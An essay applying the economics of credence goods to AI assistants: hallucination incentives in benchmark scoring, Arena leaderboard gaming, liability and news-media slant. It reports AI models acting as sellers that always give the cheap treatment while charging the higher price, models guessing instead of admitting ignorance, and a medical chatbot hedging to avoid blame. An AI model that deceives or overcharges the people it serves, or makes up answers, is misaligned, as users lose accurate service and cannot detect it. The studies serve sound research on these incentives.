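Akerlof's sellers decide whether to sell, but a mechanic also decides what to do to the car. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) models such sellers. A customer has either a minor or a major problem and doesn't know which. The expert finds out, then provides a cheap treatment that fixes only minor problems or an expensive one that fixes both. The expert can cheat by undertreating (giving the cheap treatment for a major problem), overtreating (giving the expensive one for a minor problem) or overcharging (billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one). The customer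 notices something wrong only after undertreatment, because every other combination of problem and treatment fixes the problem.

The closest parallel for an assistant is the choice between a quick answer and a slow, reasoned one. Answering a hard question quickly is undertreatment, and reasoning at length when a user asks for a synonym is overtreatment.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer proved that ordinary price-setting makes experts honest if customers are alike, they stay with the expert who diagnosed them (commitment), and there is liability, verifiability, or both. Liability means the expert has to solve the problem. Verifiability means the customer can see which treatment they received, though not whether they needed it.

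Verifiability works through prices. If the cheap treatment costs 2 and sells for 3, and the expensive one costs 6 and sells for 7, the expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. Customers who understand this will avoid experts who earn more from one treatment than the other.

Liability works with a single price. Suppose an expert charges 5 for everything and half of all problems are major. The expert earns 3 on each minor problem, loses 1 on each major one, and gives every customer the cheapest treatment that works. This depends on customers committing to the expert who diagnoses them. If they can take their diagnosis elsewhere, a rival can offer to fix only minor problems for 3, leaving the first expert with the unprofitable customers. Some experts then specialise in minor problems, and customers with major ones pay for two diagnoses.

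| Condition | What it prevents | Whether AI answers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Undertreatment | Seldom, since ordinary subscriptions don't guarantee correct answers |
| Verifiability | Overcharging | Partly, since users can often see which model they selected but not how much work an answer needed |
| Commitment | Visits to a second expert | No, since asking another assistant takes seconds |

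A flat subscription therefore has the kind of price that suits a liable expert, but the seller usually isn't liable. When experts aren't liable and customers can't verify which treatment they received, the theory predicts that experts always provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. Customers expect this, so they stop buying if the cheap treatment isn't worth that price to them, much as in Akerlof's car market.

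AI errors differ from a mechanic's lies, however. *Doing Less for More* (2025), which models customers searching among experts, distinguishes deliberate undertreatment from undertreatment that follows an honest misdiagnosis. A hallucinated date is more like a misdiagnosis, since nobody at the company decided to give that user the wrong date, but the company did decide how much to spend on preventing such errors. Dulleck and Kerschbamer deliberately left out differences in experts' skill and hidden differences in their effort. The lemons example may therefore be the better guide to ordinary factual errors, because companies in it choose between a costly accurate service and a cheap careless one.

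*Doing Less for More* also finds that more honest mistakes in diagnosis lead to more cheating when most experts are dishonest, but less when nearly all are honest. Cheating falls in the second case because the mistakes make customers trust recommendations less, so the few dishonest experts have to be more truthful to persuade them.

### Experiments with human and AI sellers

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory on 936 people, who played buyers and sellers for 16 rounds with real money at stake. The table shows how often buyers bought, how often sellers undertreated buyers with a major problem, and what share of the possible gains from trade the group achieved.

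| Setting | Buyers who bought | Undertreatment | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition, no rules | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| No competition, verifiability | 50% | 60% | 16% |
| No competition, liability | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Competition, no rules | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition, verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Competition, liability | 99% | Impossible | 92% |

Liability worked as the theory predicted, but verifiability alone had almost no effect, mainly because sellers rarely set the prices that would have removed their incentive to cheat. Competition without rules lowered treatment prices and brought in more buyers, but it did not make the market more efficient. Sellers competed on price, which buyers could see, and that kind of competition need not improve hidden quality.

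Some sellers were unselfish. Without rules or competition, 27% gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, though about as many always gave the cheap one. Buyers also reacted to bad service. Without liability or competition, 57% bought again in the round after a treatment that worked, compared with 32% after undertreatment. But these buyers always learned from their earnings when a treatment had failed. Users of an AI assistant often don't find out when an answer is wrong, so the experiment probably overstates how quickly they would react.

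Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, replaced the human sellers with an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. Without rules, 44% to 50% of people bought from the AI sellers, compared with 66% from human sellers. Buyers' caution was justified, because the AI sellers always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price, while only about 30% of human sellers planned to cheat even one customer. Markets with human sellers achieved 61% of the possible income, compared with 37% to 38% for those with AI sellers. These income figures include what people earned by not buying, so they aren't comparable with those in the table. Under liability, about 78% of people bought from either kind of seller, and the income gap between the markets disappeared.

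Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI and choose its goal. When buyers could see the goal, 80% bought, compared with 66% when they couldn't, and efficiency rose from 52% to 74% without any other rules. The share who chose a seller with a self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. So disclosing an AI's goal can partly replace liability if buyers can trust the disclosure, as they could in the experiment, where the stated goal was always the real one. An AI company can publish rules that tell its model to be truthful, but customers can't easily check how well the trained model follows them, and a model that does follow them can still be wrong.

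In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers. In a single round without rules, the AI buyers bought only from sellers instructed to maximise both sides' combined earnings. Over 16 rounds, prices fell and almost all buyers entered the market, but sellers given selfish instructions or no stated goal still planned to undertreat nearly every buyer with a major problem. The buyers focused on how low the prices were and overlooked the incentives those prices gave sellers.

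Both studies put AI models in the role of a seller who profits from cheating. Commercial assistants aren't normally instructed to maximise the seller's earnings at the user's expense, so the rates of cheating in these studies are weak evidence of how often such assistants would cheat. The findings on how people and markets respond to liability and disclosure are more likely to apply to commercial assistants.

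### Liability for wrong answers

In the laboratory, liability means that sellers simply can't undertreat. Outside it, a customer has to discover the error, prove it and show that it caused harm. In the lemons example, a careless service is worth 7 less than an accurate one and costs 5 less to provide. If the law makes careless companies compensate customers for a share k of that shortfall, carelessness stops paying only when

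7k > 5

so customers have to recover at least 71% of what they lose. If they discover and prove only one case in ten, compensation in each successful case has to exceed 50, about seven times the loss.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer describe other difficulties with liability. A repaired car may break down later for unrelated reasons, and an owner with a long guarantee has less reason to look after it. Medical treatment can fail by chance, and a court can't easily check whether a patient is still in pain. AI advice raises similar problems. If someone pays too little tax after asking an assistant, the cause may be a wrong answer or something they forgot to mention. Users who expect compensation for errors may also check the assistant's answers less.

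Liability can also make companies avoid blame instead of error. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments, in an experiment covering over 10,000 outpatient visits to a large Chinese hospital. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them.

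Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued. A company might be liable for a harmful drug recommendation, whereas patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. They note that OpenAI's guidelines for its models at the time listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as an objective.

The advice affected treatment even though only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Across everyone offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. These changes weren't necessarily bad for patients, since doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, total spending didn't change, and Chen and colleagues found no sign of worse health in the short term. The experiment didn't vary the developer's legal risk, so the chatbot's caution may partly reflect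 sound medical advice rather than liability. But if Chen and colleagues are right about the cause, liability does influence what assistants tell people, and it most strongly discourages errors that someone could trace to the company, which are unlikely to include a wrong date in a history essay.

### How AI assistants differ from the models

Many people pay nothing for an assistant, so a fall in the average price can't drive accurate companies out as it does in the lemons example. Suppose that advertising brings in 9 for each customer served, however accurate the answers are. An accurate company makes a profit of 1 per customer and stays in business, but a careless one makes 6. Free access therefore prevents the collapse without rewarding accuracy. Users of a free assistant also can't show that they value accuracy by offering to pay more for it, and they may put up with a service that they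 would cancel if they were paying.

Repeated use helps buyers judge experience goods. Suppose someone asks 200 questions a year, and their assistant gets 10% wrong while a rival gets 5% wrong. A programmer who discovers eight in ten errors would find 16 with the first assistant and 8 with the second, a large enough difference to notice. Someone asking about history who discovers one in ten would find 2 and 1, a difference that could easily be luck. Long use of the first assistant can even give this person false confidence, because the 18 errors they missed look like correct answers. In Erlei and Meub's markets too, repetition brought buyers back but did not make sellers honest.

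The same model also answers many kinds of question, which probably helps accuracy more. If a company trains a model to make fewer mistakes to keep programmers and businesses from leaving, people who ask about history may benefit without noticing. Much of the expense is in training, and the improved model may cost no more per answer than the old one. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's economic model, an expert whose good and bad treatments cost the same has no reason to provide the bad one. OpenAI's more accurate free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is consistent with this.

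Accuracy spreads in this way only to a limited extent. Longer reasoning costs more for every answer, so a company still saves money by withholding it from people who won't notice. Skills also don't always improve together. Claude Fable 5, for example, was better at recalling facts than at admitting ignorance. A user who sees an assistant write working code may therefore trust it too much on history.

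Finally, users can ask several assistants the same question. A second opinion from a mechanic takes time and money, but one from another assistant takes little of either, so the duplicated effort that economists worry about hardly matters. Suppose two assistants each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors are unrelated. If the first makes 10 errors in 100 answers, the second will contradict about 9 of them. If the second instead repeats half of the first's errors, perhaps because both models learned from the same mistaken web page, it will contradict only 5.

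Comparing assistants' answers can therefore make some credence goods more like search goods, by raising the share of errors that users notice. But users can't tell from a disagreement which assistant is right, and those who choose the more confident answer may be worse off. Those who look up the disputed fact will benefit, though few people are likely to do this for an everyday question. An AI agent could do it for them, but it would have to check facts, whereas Erlei and Meub's AI buyers mostly looked for low prices.

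## Benchmarks, leaderboards and reputation as signals of accuracy

Buyers don't have to check every answer if they can see a reliable sign of accuracy. Diners who can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen, for instance, can read the hygiene rating on its door. AI companies publish many such signs, including test scores and public leaderboard rankings. Economists have worked out when buyers can rely on signs like these.

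### When a hidden quality becomes visible

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence asked why employers value degrees. An employer can't see how productive an applicant will be but can see a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get, it can identify them even if the course taught them nothing useful. More generally, a signal can identify good sellers only if it is easier for them to get than for bad sellers.

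In the earlier lemons example, an accurate service cost 8 to provide and was worth 12 to customers, while a careless one cost 3 and was worth 5. Suppose a certificate of accuracy costs the accurate company 3 per customer and the careless one 9. The accurate company can charge 12 with the certificate and still earn 1. The careless company would earn nothing with it, so it does better charging 5 without one and earning 2. But if the certificate cost both companies 3, the careless one would earn 6 by buying it, and customers couldn't use the certificate to tell the two companies apart.

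A polished answer full of references is weak evidence that an AI model is accurate, because an inaccurate model can produce one just as easily. A test score can be a better signal, but only if the easiest way to raise it is to make the model more accurate.

Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981) that a seller will maintain quality to protect its reputation if it earns enough extra profit from its customers to fear losing them. Carl Shapiro added in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that this profit repays the seller for selling good quality at a low price when it had no reputation yet.

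Let m be a company's yearly profit on each customer when it is accurate, s the yearly saving from becoming careless, r the interest rate and d the chance each year that customers find out and leave for good. Accuracy pays if

m ≥ r × s / d

In the lemons example, s is 5. With an interest rate of 10%, a profit of 0.5 per customer is enough if customers are certain to find out within a year. If the chance that they find out within a year is only one in ten, the company needs a profit of 5 per customer, but it can't make more than 4 from customers who value the service at 12. Reputation therefore works only if the chance is at least one in eight. For the company that was funded by advertising and earned 1 per customer, the chance has to be at least one in two.

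Users' own experience of errors may do little harm to any one company's reputation. Awan, Munaf and Noor (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026) surveyed 388 people, mostly recruited from online technology forums, about seven assistants. Hallucination was among the most common frustrations with all seven. People rated Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek about equally satisfying, despite their different benchmark results. If users think that every assistant makes things up, a company whose assistant does so more often than its rivals may lose few customers. But a journalist or an independent tester can inform many customers at once, so d can be much higher than the share of errors that users notice themselves.

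Companies might also publish their error rates. In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) showed why even sellers with mediocre products might do this. Suppose five companies have error rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. If none publishes, customers assume the average of 6%, so the best company gains by publishing. The average of the other four is then 7%, which gives the company at 4% a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company is silent, and customers can guess that its error rate is the highest.

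The argument holds only if customers believe published figures, know that the company has figures, and assume the worst when it doesn't publish them. AI companies do have figures, but there are hundreds of tests, so a company can publish only the results that make it look good, and customers can't infer much from a missing one. Most customers also don't read test results, so they don't penalize a company for leaving them out.

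### Tests that reward guessing

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual scoring rules encourage models to make things up. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, a guess scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is always better. If each error costs 3 points, the guess scores

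0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2

and the model should admit that it doesn't know. With a penalty of L, guessing pays only if the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of 3.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but judging by its scoring guide, an admission of ignorance might score below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact.

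*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, shows how much this can hide. Both models answered the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The net scores in the last two rows follow from OpenAI's figures.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Net score, errors cost 1 | −51 | −4 |
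| Net score, errors cost 3 | −201 | −56 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of just over 0.04 points per error would be enough to reverse the order. But with either penalty in the table, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the research published in *Nature*, tests whether the scoring rule could stop a developer from adopting a remedy for hallucinations. Four leading models answered each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared their own two answers, and declined to answer if the two were inconsistent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who looked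 only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy for all four.

When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the conflict disappeared. The remedy did better when errors were penalised, and when they weren't, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of declining. This suggests that benchmarks could reward caution without penalising models for answering when a guess is harmless. But the experiment changed only the instructions, so it can't show that companies would train their models differently if benchmarks changed. The remedy also runs a model three times for each question, so its cost may put companies off even if the scoring doesn't.

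Most of the researchers who wrote the preprint worked at OpenAI, and developers may find it convenient to blame leaderboards. The scoring rules seem to put pressure on companies, but they don't fully excuse them, because OpenAI was free to ignore the leaderboards and to some extent did. It released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model was slightly less accurate than its predecessor.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

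Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors would arise even if every customer and every benchmark rewarded caution, because these errors originate in pretraining, before anyone's preferences affect the model. This is the main alternative to the explanation that users' wish for accuracy fails to reach the model.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their main example. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. Suppose a fifth of the birthday mentions in a training collection concern people whose birthdays appear only once. A statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about a fifth of any further mentions would concern people whose birthdays the collection never gives. A base model imitates the whole collection, so it produces birthdays for such people at about that rate, and it can only guess the dates. Kalai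 and colleagues therefore expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The proof uses the model to classify statements as valid or invalid. The classifier is given an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, and it accepts any statement to which the model assigns more than a certain probability. Apart from some correction terms, the model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If nothing in the training data distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, the classifier does little better than chance and the model nearly always gets birthdays wrong.

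For birthdays, the correction terms can be small. With 100 million training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, they lower the minimum from 20% to about 18%. This assumes error-free training data and a well-calibrated model, meaning that statements it treats as likely appear about as often as they do in the data. Mistakes in real training data would probably make things worse.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, had no independent notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia counted as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that wasn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues instead define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which is closer to what users complain about.

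Some other errors do disappear as technology improves. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 across ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Rare facts are harder, because a model can't use reasoning to recover a date that wasn't in its training data. It may find the date by searching the web, but when the search fails, it still scores higher on average by guessing if answers are graded only as right or wrong.

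According to the theory, errors are unavoidable only for base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a list of answers and a calculator could avoid all hallucinations by saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would have little use, but it shows that a company can replace wrong answers with refusals after pretraining. Pretraining can explain why a model has no reliable date to give, but whether the finished assistant invents one depends on post-training, and therefore on what the company has reason to reward.

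### Choosing the best score on Arena

Benchmarks with fixed answers can't measure everything people want from an assistant, so buyers and journalists also look at Arena, a voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Voters there reward other qualities as well as accuracy, and a company can influence its rank by appealing to their preferences or by choosing which results to publish.

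Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million Arena comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers. They found that companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

Testing more versions raises the best score even if none of them is better than the others. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that margin, if a company submitted ten identical models, the highest-scoring one would on average score about 16 points too high.

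In a second test they submitted two versions of another model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap may also be luck, but a company that picks the higher score gets a version that voters probably prefer.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to about 100 points from private testing, but LMArena replied that this figure depended on how much they assumed versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within each other's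 margin of error.

LMArena is probably right that luck adds little once a model has many new votes. But even 11 points can change which company ranks first. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Arena scores from March 2026 of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. An extra 11 points would have put either xAI or Google first. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win fewer than 52 comparisons in 100, so a buyer can learn very little about quality from first place.

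LMArena's operators also defended private testing on principle, writing that if it helps companies tune their models to millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing", according to The Decoder. That is true for qualities voters can judge. But if voters mistake confident errors for good answers, private testing helps a company find the version best at producing those errors.

Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to real voters. If it does, companies can raise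 their scores more easily by training on Arena data than by improving the model in general, which makes the score a weaker signal.

Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies the study criticised, and they disclosed this. The experiment with identical models doesn't depend on their motives, since anyone can see that the two scores differ. Their estimates of how much data each company received are harder to check.

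### The Llama 4 variant

Buyers can be misled more directly if a company tests one model and releases another. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025. People could download only a different version, which ranked 32nd after LMArena added it to the site, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

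LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and changed its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* (heise online) notes that LMArena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the tested version's name but hadn't explained that the results didn't apply to the released model.

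Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its benchmark results. But Yann LeCun, its departing chief AI scientist, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

The 30-place drop exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on Arena have nearly the same score. It still shows that Meta could make a model much more popular with voters without making the same improvement to the product. In this case outsiders discovered the substitution within days, because anyone could download the released model and compare it.

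Arena has since tightened some of its rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated April 2026) requires a company that gets a score for a model before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the public version is different, Arena removes the model until it can test that version. Any model that a company first tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes. LMArena originally promised such a label only when a company had tested more than ten versions at once. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models.

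Singh and colleagues had recommended limiting private tests, for example to three at a time, and permanently publishing every score, but Arena adopted neither proposal. Companies can still test several unreleased versions and withdraw those that do badly. The rules now make it harder to sell buyers a different model from the one voters liked, but buyers still can't see how many other versions a company tested.

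### What buyers can see in late 2026

Some tests now count errors separately. The company Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual questions about business, health, law, science and other fields, and publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score is accuracy minus the share of all questions it answers wrongly. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined.

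The hallucination rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, counting only the questions it didn't get right. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right, answers 10 wrongly and declines 10 has a rate of 50%, although only 10 of its 90 answers are wrong. A model can also get a very low rate by declining almost everything. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

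Small models can still be good at declining to answer when they lack the information. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on invented species of microbes and allowed them to answer "NA". The small gpt-5-nano made up information for only 0.5% of the species, while the worst model did so for 92%. A model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly, so the test can't show which models are useful, but it does show that many models make up answers where a cheap one rarely does.

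Artificial Analysis has also added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a combined score that companies and journalists often cite. At the same time, it dropped three older tests, including one of general knowledge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because errors now count towards a headline result. But a combined score can still hide them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 led the index with a hallucination rate of 50%.

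GPT-5.5 led the same index when it came out, but was outside the top five on most of Arena's boards, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Its hallucination rate was 86%. A buyer could have concluded that it was the best model, an unremarkable one or an unusually unreliable one, depending on which of these results they saw.

Companies publish their own figures in launch announcements and in system cards, which describe how they tested a model. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI said that results vary by a few percentage points with the exact version and test set-up, and that it had corrected the figures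 to reflect the models available to users.

Either pair of figures shows a large improvement, of about two-thirds or nearly four-fifths, but outsiders can't tell which pair is right. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about the test and omitted even the number of questions. Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies only to claims that buyers can verify, and they couldn't verify this one. Buyers also can't compare the 4.2% with the rates from AA-Omniscience, which uses different questions and may define the rate differently.

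Independent testers can supply what the companies leave out, but they have limits too. Claude Fable 5 passes some requests, mainly about biology and cybersecurity, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that one tester, Artificial Analysis, included the older model's answers in a blended score, while another, Vals AI, published two sets of results, one of which counted every refusal as a failure. Neither could test Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public.

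Companies might also train on a test's published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. So there is little sign that companies have trained on this test's public questions.

The most convincing tests grade work by whether somebody could use it. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, consists of 132 programming tasks from real projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the result. In a test of legal work developed with the company Harvey, a document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. It is hard to do well on such tests without doing good work, as Spence's condition requires. But they cover professional work, where businesses will pay somebody to define and check a good result. Nobody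 has as much reason to build a test like this for people who ask about history or their symptoms.

### Whether accuracy has improved

Accuracy is hard to track over several years because models outgrow the tests. Stanford HAI reports that benchmarks meant to last for years now become too easy within months. OpenAI wrote in 2025, for example, that some models already answered nearly every SimpleQA question correctly. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* also estimates that about 3% of the benchmark's questions contain mistakes or are ambiguous.

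AA-Omniscience allows a comparison over part of 2026. The May figures come from CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a compilation of results from Artificial Analysis, and the later ones from Artificial Analysis (2026). The share of wrong answers, Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy and the October hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 are derived from the other figures. Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, so the October results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

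| Model | Measured | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May | 55% | 22% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October (v1.1) | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October (v1.1) | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

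The best models clearly have more knowledge than they did in the spring, but whether they guess less depends on the company. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5 and got more of them right, but its extra errors cancelled the gain. By contrast, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 5% of questions, compared with 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of only 4%. The change of version can't explain much of this, since Fable 5.1 got similar results on both versions.

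So by October 2026 at least one company could build a leading model that seldom guessed, which makes it harder to blame the remaining guesses on technology alone. Carbon's caution did lead it to answer about 9 fewer questions in 100 correctly than Fable 5.1. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

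A user who hadn't seen the test results might well choose Fable 5.1 anyway. In 100 questions as hard as these, Fable 5.1 would give about 22 wrong answers and Carbon about 5. A user who notices one error in ten would catch about two from Fable 5.1 and perhaps none from Carbon. But they would notice every refusal, and Carbon would leave about 37 questions without a full answer, compared with 10 for Fable 5.1.

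## Competition between providers of information

A company that makes its model guess less, as Google did with Gemini 4 Carbon, gains customers only if people notice the difference and prefer it. The market argument's last premise is that people do both, so rivals take customers from companies that neglect accuracy. The closest case economists have studied is the news. Newspapers also sell information that few buyers can check, and they have competed for customers much longer than AI companies have.

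### Why readers mark down unwelcome news

Readers can reward news sources for agreeing with them even if they don't enjoy the agreement. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, assume that readers want only the truth and publishers want only profit, and find that publishers still slant the news.

Suppose a reader is 80% sure of some claim, X, and thinks a source is equally likely to be perfect or to answer at random. As far as the reader can tell, a perfect source has an 80% chance of reporting X and a random one has a 50% chance. If the source reports X, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

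P(perfect) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62%

If it reports that X is false, the result is

P(perfect) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29%

The reader has reasoned correctly, since bad sources contradict well-founded beliefs more often than good sources do. But when X is false, a perfectly accurate source contradicts the reader and loses their trust. An assistant that corrects a popular misconception runs the same risk.

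A publisher that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to slant its reports. Suppose a newspaper is right 90% of the time, but readers think it could be either that accurate or perfect. If it reported its evidence honestly, it would report X in 74 cases out of 100, compared with 80 for a perfect newspaper. If readers never learn the truth, its best strategy is to make up the difference by reporting X in 6 of the 26 cases where its evidence points against X. About 69% of those findings were right, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that this can leave everyone worse off, including the publisher, because readers would pay more for an honest newspaper.

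### How discovery and rivals reduce slant

The incentive changes if readers may later learn the truth. Suppose the same newspaper has evidence against X. Its readers expect honest reporting and initially give the newspaper a 50% chance of being perfect. The table shows the average chance they afterwards give it of being perfect.

| What the newspaper reports | If readers never learn the truth | If readers learn the truth |
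|---|---|---|
| X, as readers expect | 52% | 16% |
| Not X, as its evidence suggests | 43% | 36% |

Slanting information raises a provider's reputation by about 9 points if nobody finds out and lowers it by about 20 if everyone does. If profit rises in proportion to reputation, honesty is more profitable once readers learn the truth in about 30% of cases. By this estimate, a company has reason to be honest with a programmer who discovers eight in ten errors, but to tell one who discovers one in ten what they expect to hear.

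Competition helps in this model because rivals tell readers the truth. One newspaper breaks a story, and the others, which have their own reputations to protect, investigate it and report what they find. If a reader has a 10% chance of seeing each rival's report, four rivals raise the chance of learning the truth to 34%, which is enough in the example to make honesty the better choice for the first newspaper. Extra newspapers make no difference if they all have the same owner and share one reputation, because they confirm one another's stories.

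Gentzkow and Shapiro offer some evidence that feedback keeps forecasters honest. When weather forecasters predict a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Sports editors at the New York Times did not, overall, favour New York's football teams in their predictions between 1994 and 2000, although local readers would presumably have enjoyed predictions that did. Television coverage of the 2000 presidential candidates was also more even-handed in more competitive markets, but those markets may have differed in other ways.

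Competition between AI companies does little to expose their models' errors to users. Google doesn't read people's conversations with ChatGPT and publish corrections. Users find an error through a rival's model only if they ask it the same question and get a better answer.

### When readers want agreement

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike heavy slanting. Newspapers slant by leaving facts out. When unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, for example, one newspaper can give only the new level and quote a pessimist, while another gives only the small increase and quotes an optimist.

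Suppose we score beliefs about the economy from −1 for pessimists to +1 for optimists, and today's data are neutral, at 0. If readers dislike slant and contradiction equally, the best report for each reader is halfway between the data and that reader's belief. The table shows what newspapers report in each situation.

| Readers | One newspaper | Two competing newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Want only information | 0 | 0 and 0 |
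| All optimists (+1) | +0.5 | +0.5 and +0.5 |
| Spread evenly from −1 to +1 | 0 | −0.75 and +0.75 |

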